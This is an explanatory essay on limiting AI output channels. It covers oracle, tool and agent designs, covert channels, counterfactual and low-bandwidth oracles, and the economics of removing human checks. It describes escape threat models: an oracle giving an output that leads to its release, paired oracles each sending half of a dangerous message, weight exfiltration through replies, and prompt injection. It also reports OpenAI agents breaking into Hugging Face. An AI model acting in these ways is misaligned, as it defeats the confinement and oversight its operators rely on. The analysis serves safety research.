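# The Market Value of AI Output Channels and the Loosening of Limits on What Deployed Models Can Send and Do

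## What output channels are and why anyone would restrict them

An output channel is any route by which a deployed AI model's output reaches people, software or the physical world. Examples include a chat window and a connection that lets a model run code or charge a credit card. The first commercial language models returned short pieces of text to a person, who decided what to do with them. Today's models also browse the web, run programs, operate other software and work for hours unattended. AI companies have at times limited these channels, mostly for safety. They have since lifted many of those limits, partly because customers pay more for a model that can do more.

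Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's flight, eight later flights still have seats, and she asks a model for help. One version compares the eight and recommends the best, which she can book herself or ignore. Another fills in the booking form and waits for her to press "confirm". A third, with wider permissions, picks the flight, pays for it and sends her the boarding pass.

The version that only names a flight is an oracle, meaning an AI system allowed only to answer questions. It is also a tool AI, which computes and displays recommendations that people then carry out or ignore. The version that drafts the booking keeps a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve the output before it takes effect. The version that books is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. It acts through tool calls, which are outputs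 that a program executes, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The terms can be confusing because a tool AI makes few or no tool calls, and a model that makes many is usually an agent.

Picking one flight out of eight takes three bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers can single out one item in eight. The choice takes three bits in every version, but the versions differ in how much happens afterwards without the passenger's decision. Channel width, the measure of how much a channel lets through, therefore has to count both the bits and the range of effects the output can have before a person decides anything.

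### Four ways to narrow a channel

An information-flow restriction is a deliberate limit on what a model may read, what it may send, how much, or to whom. Oracle-style deployment means selling or supplying a model only through a channel that gives answers and takes no actions. Most real products fall between that and full agency, and an early one illustrates nearly all the available limits. In June 2020, OpenAI opened a "text in, text out" API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model and receives its output (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI had to approve each customer's application before it went live. The launch page listed constraints that could make an application safer, including length limits, content filters, topic limits and a human in the loop.

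**The amount of output.** OpenAI capped the length of the text its models generated. Developers measure this length in tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a cap of 100 tokens allows about 75 words. A low-bandwidth oracle is limited much further. It can only choose from a short list of permitted answers, and if those are yes and no, each answer is a single bit. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had worked out such designs with a co-author before OpenAI opened its API.

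Some restrictions limited the content of a model's output. A topic limit on the API kept an application to its subject, so that a revision aid for chemistry students would not write political leaflets. Content filters screened the model's output before the user saw it.

The effect of an output depends partly on who or what receives it. When Google Maps shows a route to a driver, the driver may know that a bridge along it is closed and go another way. If the same route goes straight to the steering software of a driverless car, nobody is there to overrule it.

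Limiting what a model can read also limits what it can disclose. The 2020 API worked from the text that the customer sent, and OpenAI's list of constraints also included a limit on the length of that text. A model that has never seen a passenger's passport number cannot disclose it. Security engineers call data leaving a protected computer system egress, and the surest way to prevent it is to keep the data out of the model's reach. Reading also exposes a model to prompt injection, in which text planted in the material it reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. For example, an airline review page could contain a hidden instruction to forward the passport number to a stranger.

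A developer can tighten any of these limits while leaving the others alone, but a tight limit on one may achieve little if another stays loose. The single word "yes" can move a million dollars if it goes to a bank's payment program, while a 5,000-word essay that only its reader sees has no direct effect. Reading and sending are the hardest to limit separately, because a model must send a request to fetch a web page, and that request can carry data, for instance as extra characters at the end of the address. This is one reason developers who let a model write and run code often use a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which the code runs without reaching other systems.

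### Misuse, and models with ends of their own

There are two reasons to restrict a model's output channels despite the drawbacks. The first is misuse, such as when a customer wants the model to produce spam or malicious code, or an outsider takes control of it by prompt injection. The second is misalignment, which means that the model itself may pursue goals its developers did not want.

OpenAI set early limits on its products because it was concerned that users would misuse them. The 2020 launch page listed harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement) as grounds for cutting off a customer. It described open-ended applications, which let anyone generate large amounts of text on demand, as the most open to abuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) attributes the cap on output length to concern about influence operations,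 covert campaigns to sway public opinion in which people had until then written long misleading articles by hand.

By 2026 the second motive had become a practical concern. That August OpenAI described how it had responded after its own AI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored "a more limited and secure path" for code and went through the remaining workloads one at a time. In October it stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, after what *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) called a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, includes both motives in a heading about protecting released models against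 "misuse and misalignment at scale".

The strictest of the 2026 measures applied inside the laboratory, to systems no customer was using, so customers lost nothing they were paying for. OpenAI said its tighter research security still came with "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Which limits make sense depends on why a company adopts them. A company worried about misuse can vet its customers, monitor what they do and close accounts, and as it learns who abuses the product, it has grounds to relax the rules for everyone else. Vetting customers doesn't help if the model itself is the problem. A record of good behaviour is also weak evidence of safety, because a sufficiently capable model with bad aims might behave well while its channel is narrow and somebody is watching. Removing a limit adopted against misalignment therefore seems to require a better reason than removing one adopted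 against spam.

### Confinement, oracles and tools

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before there were AI models to confine. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a program someone else wrote and owns. The customer gives the program confidential data and wants to be sure that none of it reaches the owner. Lampson asked how to confine the program so that it could pass information only to the customer who called it.

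Lampson listed several ways a program might leak data. It might remember the data until its owner next calls it, save the data in the owner's files, or send the owner a message. Less obviously, it could encode data in the amount it charges, since the owner must receive a copy of the bill. Some systems refuse to open a file that another program is using, so one program can signal to another, one bit at a time, by holding a file open or releasing it. A program can also vary its load on the machine and let an accomplice measure the slowdown. Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information.

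One sufficient rule was total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, but Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical". A less drastic rule was to let the customer determine whatever went into the other channels, for instance by computing the bill from a published price list. Enforcing this on covert channels might mean deliberately slowing the program down. Lampson conceded that enforcement could take a lot of resources, and suggested that customers who could tolerate some leakage limit the amount instead. He estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted form could carry only "a few bits or tens of bits". His proposal already treated safety as a matter of degree, measured in bits, and accepted some leakage when preventing all of it would take too many resources.

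Lampson left the program's answer unrestricted because a customer given a wrong answer would hold the evidence and could demand restitution. That is reasonable for a payroll program, but much less reassuring if the program is cleverer than the customer and its wrong answers are persuasive.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper reviewed various methods of controlling such a system and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. It concluded that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Answers can affect the world because people act on them.

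In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different approach based on the distinction between tools and agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, partly because it had neglected this distinction. Both kinds of software, he wrote, begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool summarizes the calculation for a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user free to reject it. He thought of an oracle, as the charity discussed it, as an agent trapped in a box, while a tool, in his view, had no wants and therefore no reason to deceive anyone.

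The disagreement is about whether the calculating can be free of goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the charity Karnofsky was criticizing, had argued in an earlier piece that it cannot. To give a very good answer, a system must choose what to find out and which lines of thought to follow, then pick one reply from an enormous number of possible ones. In Yudkowsky's view, these choices are already the pursuit of a goal, even if the answer looks harmless. Karnofsky held that the two steps were separable in nearly all existing software and, with less confidence, that they would be in far more intelligent systems.

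Karnofsky's narrow engineering point, that a developer can leave out the instruction to execute, holds for language models. Their text does nothing until a person or a program acts on it, and the same model can be connected to a chat window or a booking system. But a developer can also put that instruction back without building a new model.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted AI systems into four "castes", which are summarized in *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter. An oracle answers questions; even a pocket calculator is a narrow one. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue long-range goals. A tool, as in Karnofsky's account, is software not designed to pursue goals. The airline passenger's booking agent is a genie if it stops once she has a seat, and closer to a sovereign if it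 manages her travel all year without asking. Bostrom also allowed for a genie or sovereign that describes what it will do before doing it, much like the draft she has to confirm.

Bostrom did not think it was obvious which castes were safer. An oracle that works exactly as intended still gives great power to whoever asks the questions. The castes can also imitate one another, so the difference between them depends on how people set up and use the system. The reading group's notes add that someone has to be present to give instructions and consent, which costs money and can be very slow, and that closely supervised systems may be unable to compete with systems that need less supervision.

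### Whether a limit lasts

Karnofsky had heard a version of this last objection, that people would build agents to gain power before rival teams did. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the proper remedy was security against such people. He did not discuss the ordinary commercial motive. The passenger would rather have a seat than a recommendation, and a company can charge her more for the seat, so even a company with no interest in power has a reason to build agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the economic case at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

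On its 2020 launch page, OpenAI described the API as "a revenue source" that would help cover its costs. It also explained that selling access, unlike giving the model away, let it start with tight limits and "broaden access over time". The limits were provisional from the start, and OpenAI, which would decide when to relax them, stood to earn money from doing so.

OpenAI's retreat from internet access in 2026 is evidence that a company will sometimes narrow a channel at its own expense, at least after a scare and in its own laboratory. For products on sale, whether a restriction lasts when removing it would make the product worth more depends on how much customers will pay for each loosened restriction, and on whether enough of them will pay for a model that only answers. Sales totals alone cannot settle this. AI companies usually report them as run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled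 up to a full year, and a single figure does not separate what customers paid for answers from what they paid for actions.

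## How to measure a channel, and what a narrow answer is worth

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each from a fixed vocabulary whose size limits how much information a token can carry. OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, a program introduced with GPT-4o that splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary of about 200,000. Picking one of 200,000 tokens takes log2(200,000) bits, or about 17.6, just as picking one of eight flights takes three. A 500-token reply therefore carries at most about 8,800 bits, or 1.1 kilobytes.

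Real text carries far less, because a reader can guess much of it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the standard measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every token in a text. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is called log-perplexity. It is measured in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts it to bits. "Chocolate" carries three bits if the model gave it a probability of one in eight, and none if the model gave it a probability of 1.

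*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a measured average of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, long ago estimated one bit per character of English. The two figures are consistent, since a token usually covers three or four characters. At this rate a 500-token reply carries about 1,850 bits, roughly a fifth of the ceiling.

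The 3.7-bit figure is an upper bound, because a better predictor would give a lower figure for the same text. Predictors are improving quickly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes training a language model as training a compressor, and published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5. The figures were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase, so they are weak evidence about prose. On that code, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. The recent rate is a little under a quarter of a bit per token per year.

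Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that per-token figures also depend on the tokenizer. OpenAI's older cl100k tokenizer has about half as many tokens as its newer one, which lowers the ceiling on bits per token by about one bit, but it tends to split the same text into more tokens. Bits per character would be a fairer unit for comparing companies.

### Smuggling a model out through its own replies

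This kind of precision matters little to someone buying a chatbot, but it matters more when someone tries to send something through a channel that was never meant to carry it. The most valuable thing to steal this way is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who had them could run the model without any restrictions.

A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 17.6 bits per token, sending it out as text would take about 450 billion tokens. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's output at about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. At that volume, the theft would have taken up all of the output from OpenAI's models for more than three days. OpenAI has many more users now, so the same leak would be a smaller share of its traffic. At the rate reported in Sunil (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI's top user consumes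 100 billion tokens a month*, the heaviest user would need four and a half months to extract a terabyte, and probably longer, because tokens consumed normally include text the model reads as well as text it writes.

These figures also assume the best case for the thief. Text that carries 17.6 bits per token is a random string of tokens, which any reader would notice. Replies that passed for ordinary prose could carry at most about 3.7 bits per token, so the thief would need over 2 trillion tokens. An ordinary network connection running at a gigabit per second could copy the same terabyte in two and a quarter hours, which is the argument for limiting how much data can leave data centres.

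### Counting effects as well as bits

The bit count is nearly all that matters for theft, but it is a poor guide to most other harms. Suppose a company lets a model pay its suppliers. Choosing one of 1,000 approved suppliers takes 10 bits, and specifying an amount up to a million dollars, to the cent, takes another 27. An order to pay a supplier up to a million dollars therefore takes 37 bits, about as much information as ten tokens of ordinary prose.

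A simple way to measure the other half of channel width is to count the effects that no person approves.

| What the model sends | Bits, roughly | Effects no person approves |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight flights, shown to the passenger | 3 | 0 |
| One of eight flights, sent to a booking system | 3 | 1 |
| A payment order, sent to a bank | 37 | 1 |
| A 500-token reply, shown to a reader | 1,850 | 0 |
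| 200 commands of 20 tokens each, run overnight | 15,000 | up to 200 |

The count of effects is crude. It treats a $5 refund and a $5 million transfer alike, so a company would want to cap the size of each effect too. It also leaves out effects that a person approved without reviewing. A clerk who confirms 400 bookings an hour has no time to review most of them, so an accurate count would include most of them.

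A zero in the last column doesn't guarantee safety either, because the person who reads an answer may act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) begin with this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They suppose that the box around an oracle is perfect, so that only its answers can get out. In their worst case, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and can give at least one output that would eventually lead to its release. An oracle that maximizes reward will send that output. They propose two designs meant to be safe even in this case.

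### The counterfactual oracle

Switching an oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove any reason to manipulate the reader. It would also remove any reason to be right. The counterfactual oracle avoids this with a kind of lottery. Someone asks it for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it outputs a number o. What follows depends on chance:

1. With some small probability an "erasure event", E, occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits until the true value of F is known, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.
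2. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down at once. Only afterwards do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R' = I_E R

where R is the score for accuracy and I_E equals 1 if the erasure happened and 0 if it did not. A manipulative answer earns nothing in either case. When there are readers to manipulate, the reward is already fixed at zero, and when there is a reward to win, there are no readers. The oracle cannot know in advance which case it is in, so its best policy is to answer every question as if nobody will read the reply.

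The score also has to reward honesty, so it should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the oracle reports the true expected value of F. The usual example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If a company's profit will be 0 or 10 with equal probability, an answer of 5 always loses 25 points, while an answer of 10 loses either nothing or 100 points, for an average loss of 50. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general formula, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g'(o), which works for any strictly convex differentiable function g. Setting g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule plus F², a term the answer cannot change.

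Because the oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, it predicts what F would be if nobody saw the prediction. This can differ from the actual value of F, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed in an experiment. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When the public saw the prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure.

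The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error went to zero on those but not on the published predictions. It predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6 if left alone, and the company then made 7.8.

The design accepts this inaccuracy in order to remove an incentive to influence the outcome. Under the experiment's formula, an ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would score perfectly by announcing 10.5 for the same company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The prediction would be accurate only because publishing it raised the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for accuracy on published predictions, so it has no reason to raise the profit. The experiment illustrates this incentive, but a network this small could not have planned an escape, and its behaviour is not evidence about whether a far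 more capable system would stay within the scheme.

The design restricts a business in unusual ways. It puts no limit on the amount of output, and one erasure event can cover many questions, with the scores added together, but an automated system must be able to mark the answers later. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and feeds in the result. Some answers the customer pays for will be erased, and the customer may not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could predict the second query and would then be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. A trading firm that could tolerate losing one forecast in a hundred might accept those terms, but a hospital waiting for a diagnosis could not.

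### The low-bandwidth oracle

The second design lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The operators make a list, L, of permitted outputs and check that none could lead to an escape. To allow more general answers, they might instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, although Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating it.

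The list also partly defines the question. If L is a list of companies on a stock exchange, the implied question might be which share will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the length of the list and r is the rank of the chosen share at the end of the week. With 32 companies, picking the best performer earns 1, picking the worst earns 0, and the rewards for the other ranks are evenly spaced in between.

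The reward has to be episodic, meaning that the oracle's choice depends only on the reward for its next output. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists a related precaution, resetting the oracle after each question so that it cannot manipulate its users over many answers.

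An oracle of this kind can still make its own predictions come true, because people read its answers. If it predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy the share and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is still the best after it is announced, a property they call "top answer preserving". The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome instead of predicting it.

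Some useful questions, such as which of several research projects deserves funding, have no answer that anyone can look up afterwards. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding both the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle by how much better its pick did. That comparison can be entirely subjective, but the customer has to fund a second project every time.

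The most awkward limit is that answers that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but the two halves can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, and the operators have checked only the halves. Similarly, an inspector who approved a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia separately would miss the poisonous gas that they make together.

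Operators can still do this safely if they can verify the first half, give the oracle that wrote it its reward and shut that oracle down before they ask for the second half. If nobody can tell whether the first half is right until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when someone reads the whole message. This design therefore works best for questions that break into small parts, each of which people can check before going on to the next.

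The counterfactual oracle is safe only to the extent that the system pursues the reward its designers set. If training has left it with some other goal, it may forgo the reward and send a manipulative message, and the channel will not stop it. The low-bandwidth design restricts the system to a list of 32 approved answers, whatever its goal. That makes it the more dependable design when nobody knows the model's goals, so the value of its answers matters a good deal.

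### The value of choosing from a list

An answer of b bits can pick one option out of 2^b. Assume, for illustration, that the options' values are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the oracle always picks the best. The expected gain over picking at random is then the expected value of the largest of 2^b draws minus their mean. It depends only on the number of options and the standard deviation, which measures how much the options differ.

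| Bits | Options | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Added by the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.25 | 0.20 |

Each additional bit is worth less than the one before. The first 5 bits provide nearly two thirds of the gain from 10 bits. Increasing to 20 bits, enough to choose from a list of a million options, raises the gain only to about 4.9.

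Suppose a shop is choosing an advertisement, and the profits from different advertisements have a standard deviation of $10,000. One bit is worth $5,600, 5 bits are worth $20,700 and 10 bits are worth $32,500. If each advertisement costs $100 to make, the 32 needed for a 5-bit choice cost $3,200 and leave the shop $17,500 ahead, while the 1,024 needed for a 10-bit choice cost $102,400 and leave it about $70,000 behind. The shop would therefore stop at around 5 bits even if nobody had restricted the channel.

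Real oracles make mistakes. If the correlation between the oracle's ranking and the true values is 0.5, every gain in the table halves, and a 5-bit answer is worth about as much as a flawless 2-bit one. A better model can therefore give more valuable answers through the same narrow channel, so a limit on bits does not remove the incentive to improve the model.

The pattern in the table also depends on the options' values being normally distributed, which isn't true of some important choices. Among start-up companies or candidate drugs, a few options may be worth more than all the rest together. If the chance of finding an option above a given value falls as the inverse square of that value, each added bit multiplies the expected value of the best option by about 1.4, so the tenth bit adds much more than the first. An investor looking for the one company in a thousand that will pay for all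 the others therefore has good reason to want a long list.

The falling returns apply within a single question, and each new question starts again at the top of the table. Ten yes-or-no answers about ten unrelated decisions with similar stakes bring in 5.6 standard deviations, against 3.25 for one 10-bit answer about one decision. So a company with a narrow channel will usually earn more from asking many small questions than from asking a few bigger ones. Products with narrow outputs already work this way. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives a maximum of 400 questions per request. Even at one bit each, a full request returns 400 bits, eighty times the limit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Asking for a great many short answers makes them profitable, but it also weakens the safety argument unless the questions are separate enough for people to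 check each one alone.

### Choosing and making

The calculation assumes that the options already exist. For much of what customers buy from AI companies, they don't.

A program of 10,000 tokens is perhaps a thousand lines of code. Code is fairly predictable, so we can assume that each token carries only one bit, which favors a short list. The program still contains 10,000 bits, and a list long enough to be sure of including it would have 2^10,000 entries, a number with more than 3,000 digits. No one can write that list, let alone check it for dangerous items.

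Building the program in small steps doesn't help much either. At 5 bits an answer, the customer would need to ask 2,000 questions, and someone would have to prepare 32 candidate continuations for each. At three minutes a question, this would take 100 hours, and a competent programmer could probably write the program unaided in that time. The finished program would also combine 2,000 approved pieces without anyone having approved the whole, which is the cupboard problem on a much larger scale.

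A company could ask a second model to write the options. The shop could then have its 1,024 advertisements for pennies, which would completely change the sums above. But the second model's output would reach the public, through a channel as wide as an advertisement, and the restriction would hold only for the model that chooses. The restriction could still be worth having if the model that writes is weak and well understood, and only the one that chooses is powerful enough to worry about. The customer would then get work no better than the best the weaker model can do.

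So a tight limit takes little value from tasks in which the options exist before the model is asked. A bank that sees a suspicious payment can let it through, block it or send it to an investigator, and a better model won't add much to that list. A drug company already has a library of compounds and can afford to test a few of them. Thirty bits are enough to pick one web page out of a billion, all written by other people, but nobody could vet a billion pages, so such a search would not meet Armstrong and O'Rourke's standard. Forecasts also keep their value, since a probability to the nearest percentage point takes under 7 bits and can eventually be checked against what happens.

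A narrow channel cannot support drafting, tutoring, conversation or most programming, because the customer is paying for the text itself. But a programming customer whose problem somebody has already solved may need only a pointer to an existing software package, and twenty bits can identify one among a million.

A model can write a long proof and still send out almost nothing. Sarma and Hay discuss interactive theorem provers, which verify every step of a proof and which engineers use to check critical software and hardware. A model could write a proof of any length inside a sandbox and pass it to the prover, which would release a single bit if the proof held. An aircraft manufacturer that wants to know whether its control software can ever freeze in flight might pay a great deal for that bit without asking to see the proof. The manufacturer would need to trust the prover, though, and Sarma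 and Hay warn that a more general AI system might exploit flaws in components like these to manipulate the people who rely on them.

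## Why wider channels earn more

Some customers need only a choice from a list of approved options, but most people who ask a question intend to do something with the answer. Gwern Branwen's economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from this point. People ask Google Maps for a route because they want to get somewhere, and they would be happier still if they didn't have to drive there.

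Gwern also claims that a system able to act will give better answers, because it can choose what to learn from, run tests and search for information it lacks. If so, a company that sells only answers will be at a disadvantage because its answers will be worse as well as less convenient.

### What a human check costs

How much time an agent saves depends on how much of the job stays with a person. Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use to predict the gain from adding processors, covers this case too. If a share p of a task becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

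S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an insurance claim takes 60 minutes to settle, including 10 minutes for a person to check the result. If a model does the other 50 minutes of work in one minute, the claim takes 11 minutes, which is about 5.5 times as fast. A model that did its part instantly would make the process only 6 times as fast, because the 10 minutes of checking would remain. If the model takes one minute but the insurer checks only one claim in ten, checking averages 1 minute per claim and the total averages 2 minutes, which is 30 times as fast.

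Once the model is fast, loosening the check saves far more time than speeding up the model further. Before the insurer had a model, checking only one claim in ten would have cut the average time per claim from 60 minutes to 51, which was hardly worth the risk. With the model, the same change cuts it from 11 minutes to 2.

A buyer can estimate the value of removing human approval from the reviewer time it saves. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and each check takes ten minutes, a check costs $10. Skipping nine checks in ten saves an average of $9 a claim, or $90,000 a month for an insurer with 10,000 claims a month. Before allowing for mistakes, the insurer would pay up to that much each month for a product that let it skip those checks.

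The calculation assumes that claims are processed one at a time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted hardware design, points out that steps in real workflows overlap. A reviewer can check one claim while the model prepares the next, so the insurer settles one every 10 minutes instead of every 11, and the check is still the slowest step. Hiring nine more reviewers would let the checks keep up with the model, but each claim would still cost $10 to review, so the insurer's bottleneck is mainly a matter of wages. A trading firm can't reduce its delay by hiring, because ten people looking at the same order are no quicker than one. In Gwern's example, if a person accounts for half of the delay in each trade, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast.

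*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same ceiling to human effort in general, except that the parts of a job that are new to the model set the limit instead of the check. It also gives a standard counterpoint to Amdahl, Gustafson's law, under which people can use the extra speed to take on more work in the same time. An insurer might start examining small claims that it used to pay without review. Real gains can also fall well short of the ceiling. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of models that divided a job between them, and the speed-up stayed significantly below Amdahl's figure even on work that was easy to split.

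### Dropping the checks in between

A longer job has many points at which a person might look at the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a sequence of steps and let a firm hand a run of consecutive steps to a model, with a person checking only the last output. If the check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

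t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

because the model repeats the whole run until the person accepts the result. The check takes the same time however many steps come before it, so the firm gains by making each one cover more steps.

The worked example has three steps. If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two, which take 25 and 6 units of time, and the model should do the third, which needs about 4.4 units of checking. The total is 35.4 units. If the model does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the total falls to 15.6, even though the model gets the middle step right only 30% of the time and needs about four attempts on average to complete the run.

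Unreliable steps limit how many checkpoints a firm can remove. If the final check takes 4 units of human time, a run of 30 steps that each succeed 90% of the time would take 94 units, since almost every attempt would fail. At 99% per step, the same run takes 5.4. As models become more reliable, firms therefore remove checkpoints that they had good reason to keep a year earlier.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the person at the end recognizes every failure. A wrong figure in the second step can end up in a plausible final report, in which case the firm saved time only because nobody caught the error. The data at least fit the pattern. Using records of what people do with Anthropic's models, Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI carries out are next to each other more often than chance would produce, and that AI is more likely to do a similar step when it also does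 the neighbouring ones. For most occupations they had to rely on a language model to order the steps, though its ordering largely agreed with two sets of workflows that no model had ordered.

Automating some tasks also gives a reason to keep a person on the others. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one bad task spoils the rest. When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time for those that remain. A reviewer who no longer prepares claims can review them more carefully, and careful review is worth more when everything else depends on it. But according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that slowly improving human labor holds back growth in the economy as a whole, even if AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas.

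### Acting in order to answer

A simple experiment illustrates Gwern's claim about better answers. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to one part in a thousand, the dose at which a compound starts to kill cells. A model needs about a thousand results if the doses are random, but ten are enough if it picks each dose itself, because it can halve the remaining range with every test.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects cases like this from across machine learning, including models that select which part of an image to examine closely and models that choose the training examples they would learn most from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that appeared in none of the human games in its data.

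Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool, so it does as well as a tool when actions don't help and better when they do. Gwern concedes that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments.

A customer also has to assume that the ability to act does no harm while it sits unused, which is doubtful. Attackers have much more reason to try prompt injection on a model with access to a company's bank account than on one that can only recommend a payment. Buyers have to consider the worst outcomes too, which the proof leaves out because it compares the best that each system can do.

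Improving a model's answers also takes less of the output channel than the argument may suggest, because much of the acting that improves them happens during training or inside the computation, without a customer present. A developer can train a model by trial and error, let it run tests in a sandbox and still sell only its answers. Each AlphaGo move was a choice among at most 361 points on a board, which takes under nine bits to send. The argument applies more strongly to limits on what a model may read. A model that cannot look up this morning's fares will recommend worse flights than one that can, and looking them up means sending a search request outside.

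The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the link between agency and intelligence. He sees agents as a specialized use of a general predictor. A model like GPT-3.5 gets nearly all its ability from learning to predict text, which took about 99.9% of the computing power, and a light extra layer turns it into a chatbot or an agent. No developer could run trillions of training steps if each had to wait for an action to succeed or fail in the world.

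Barak's figure describes an earlier generation of models. Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. But even if Barak is right, a company that sells only answers still has reason to worry. Barak does not claim that tools can bring the same economic benefits as agents, and if only a thin layer is needed to turn a model into an agent, that layer is also easy to add.

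An online post called *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. When someone asks a capable system for the best plan, the system is an unusually powerful resource for carrying it out, so the best plan will often be to put the system in charge. One commenter objected that a person sets the task and its limits, and that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another worried that people will turn a tool into an agent gradually, since "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

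### What the buyer weighs

Whether each little bit is a good idea depends on a sum that any buyer can do. The wide channel is the better choice if

V > C + qL

where V is its extra value over the narrow channel, C is its extra cost, q is the chance of an incident and L is the loss that an incident would cause the buyer. Suppose a shop would gain $100 a month by letting a model issue refunds instead of drafting them, at no extra charge, with a 1% chance of an incident each month. The shop breaks even if an incident costs it $10,000, and should choose the wide channel if it expects to lose less. If the seller charges $40 a month for the wider version, the break-even loss falls to $6,000. If the seller then makes incidents ten times rarer, it rises to $60,000, so spending on safety can be a way to sell wider channels.

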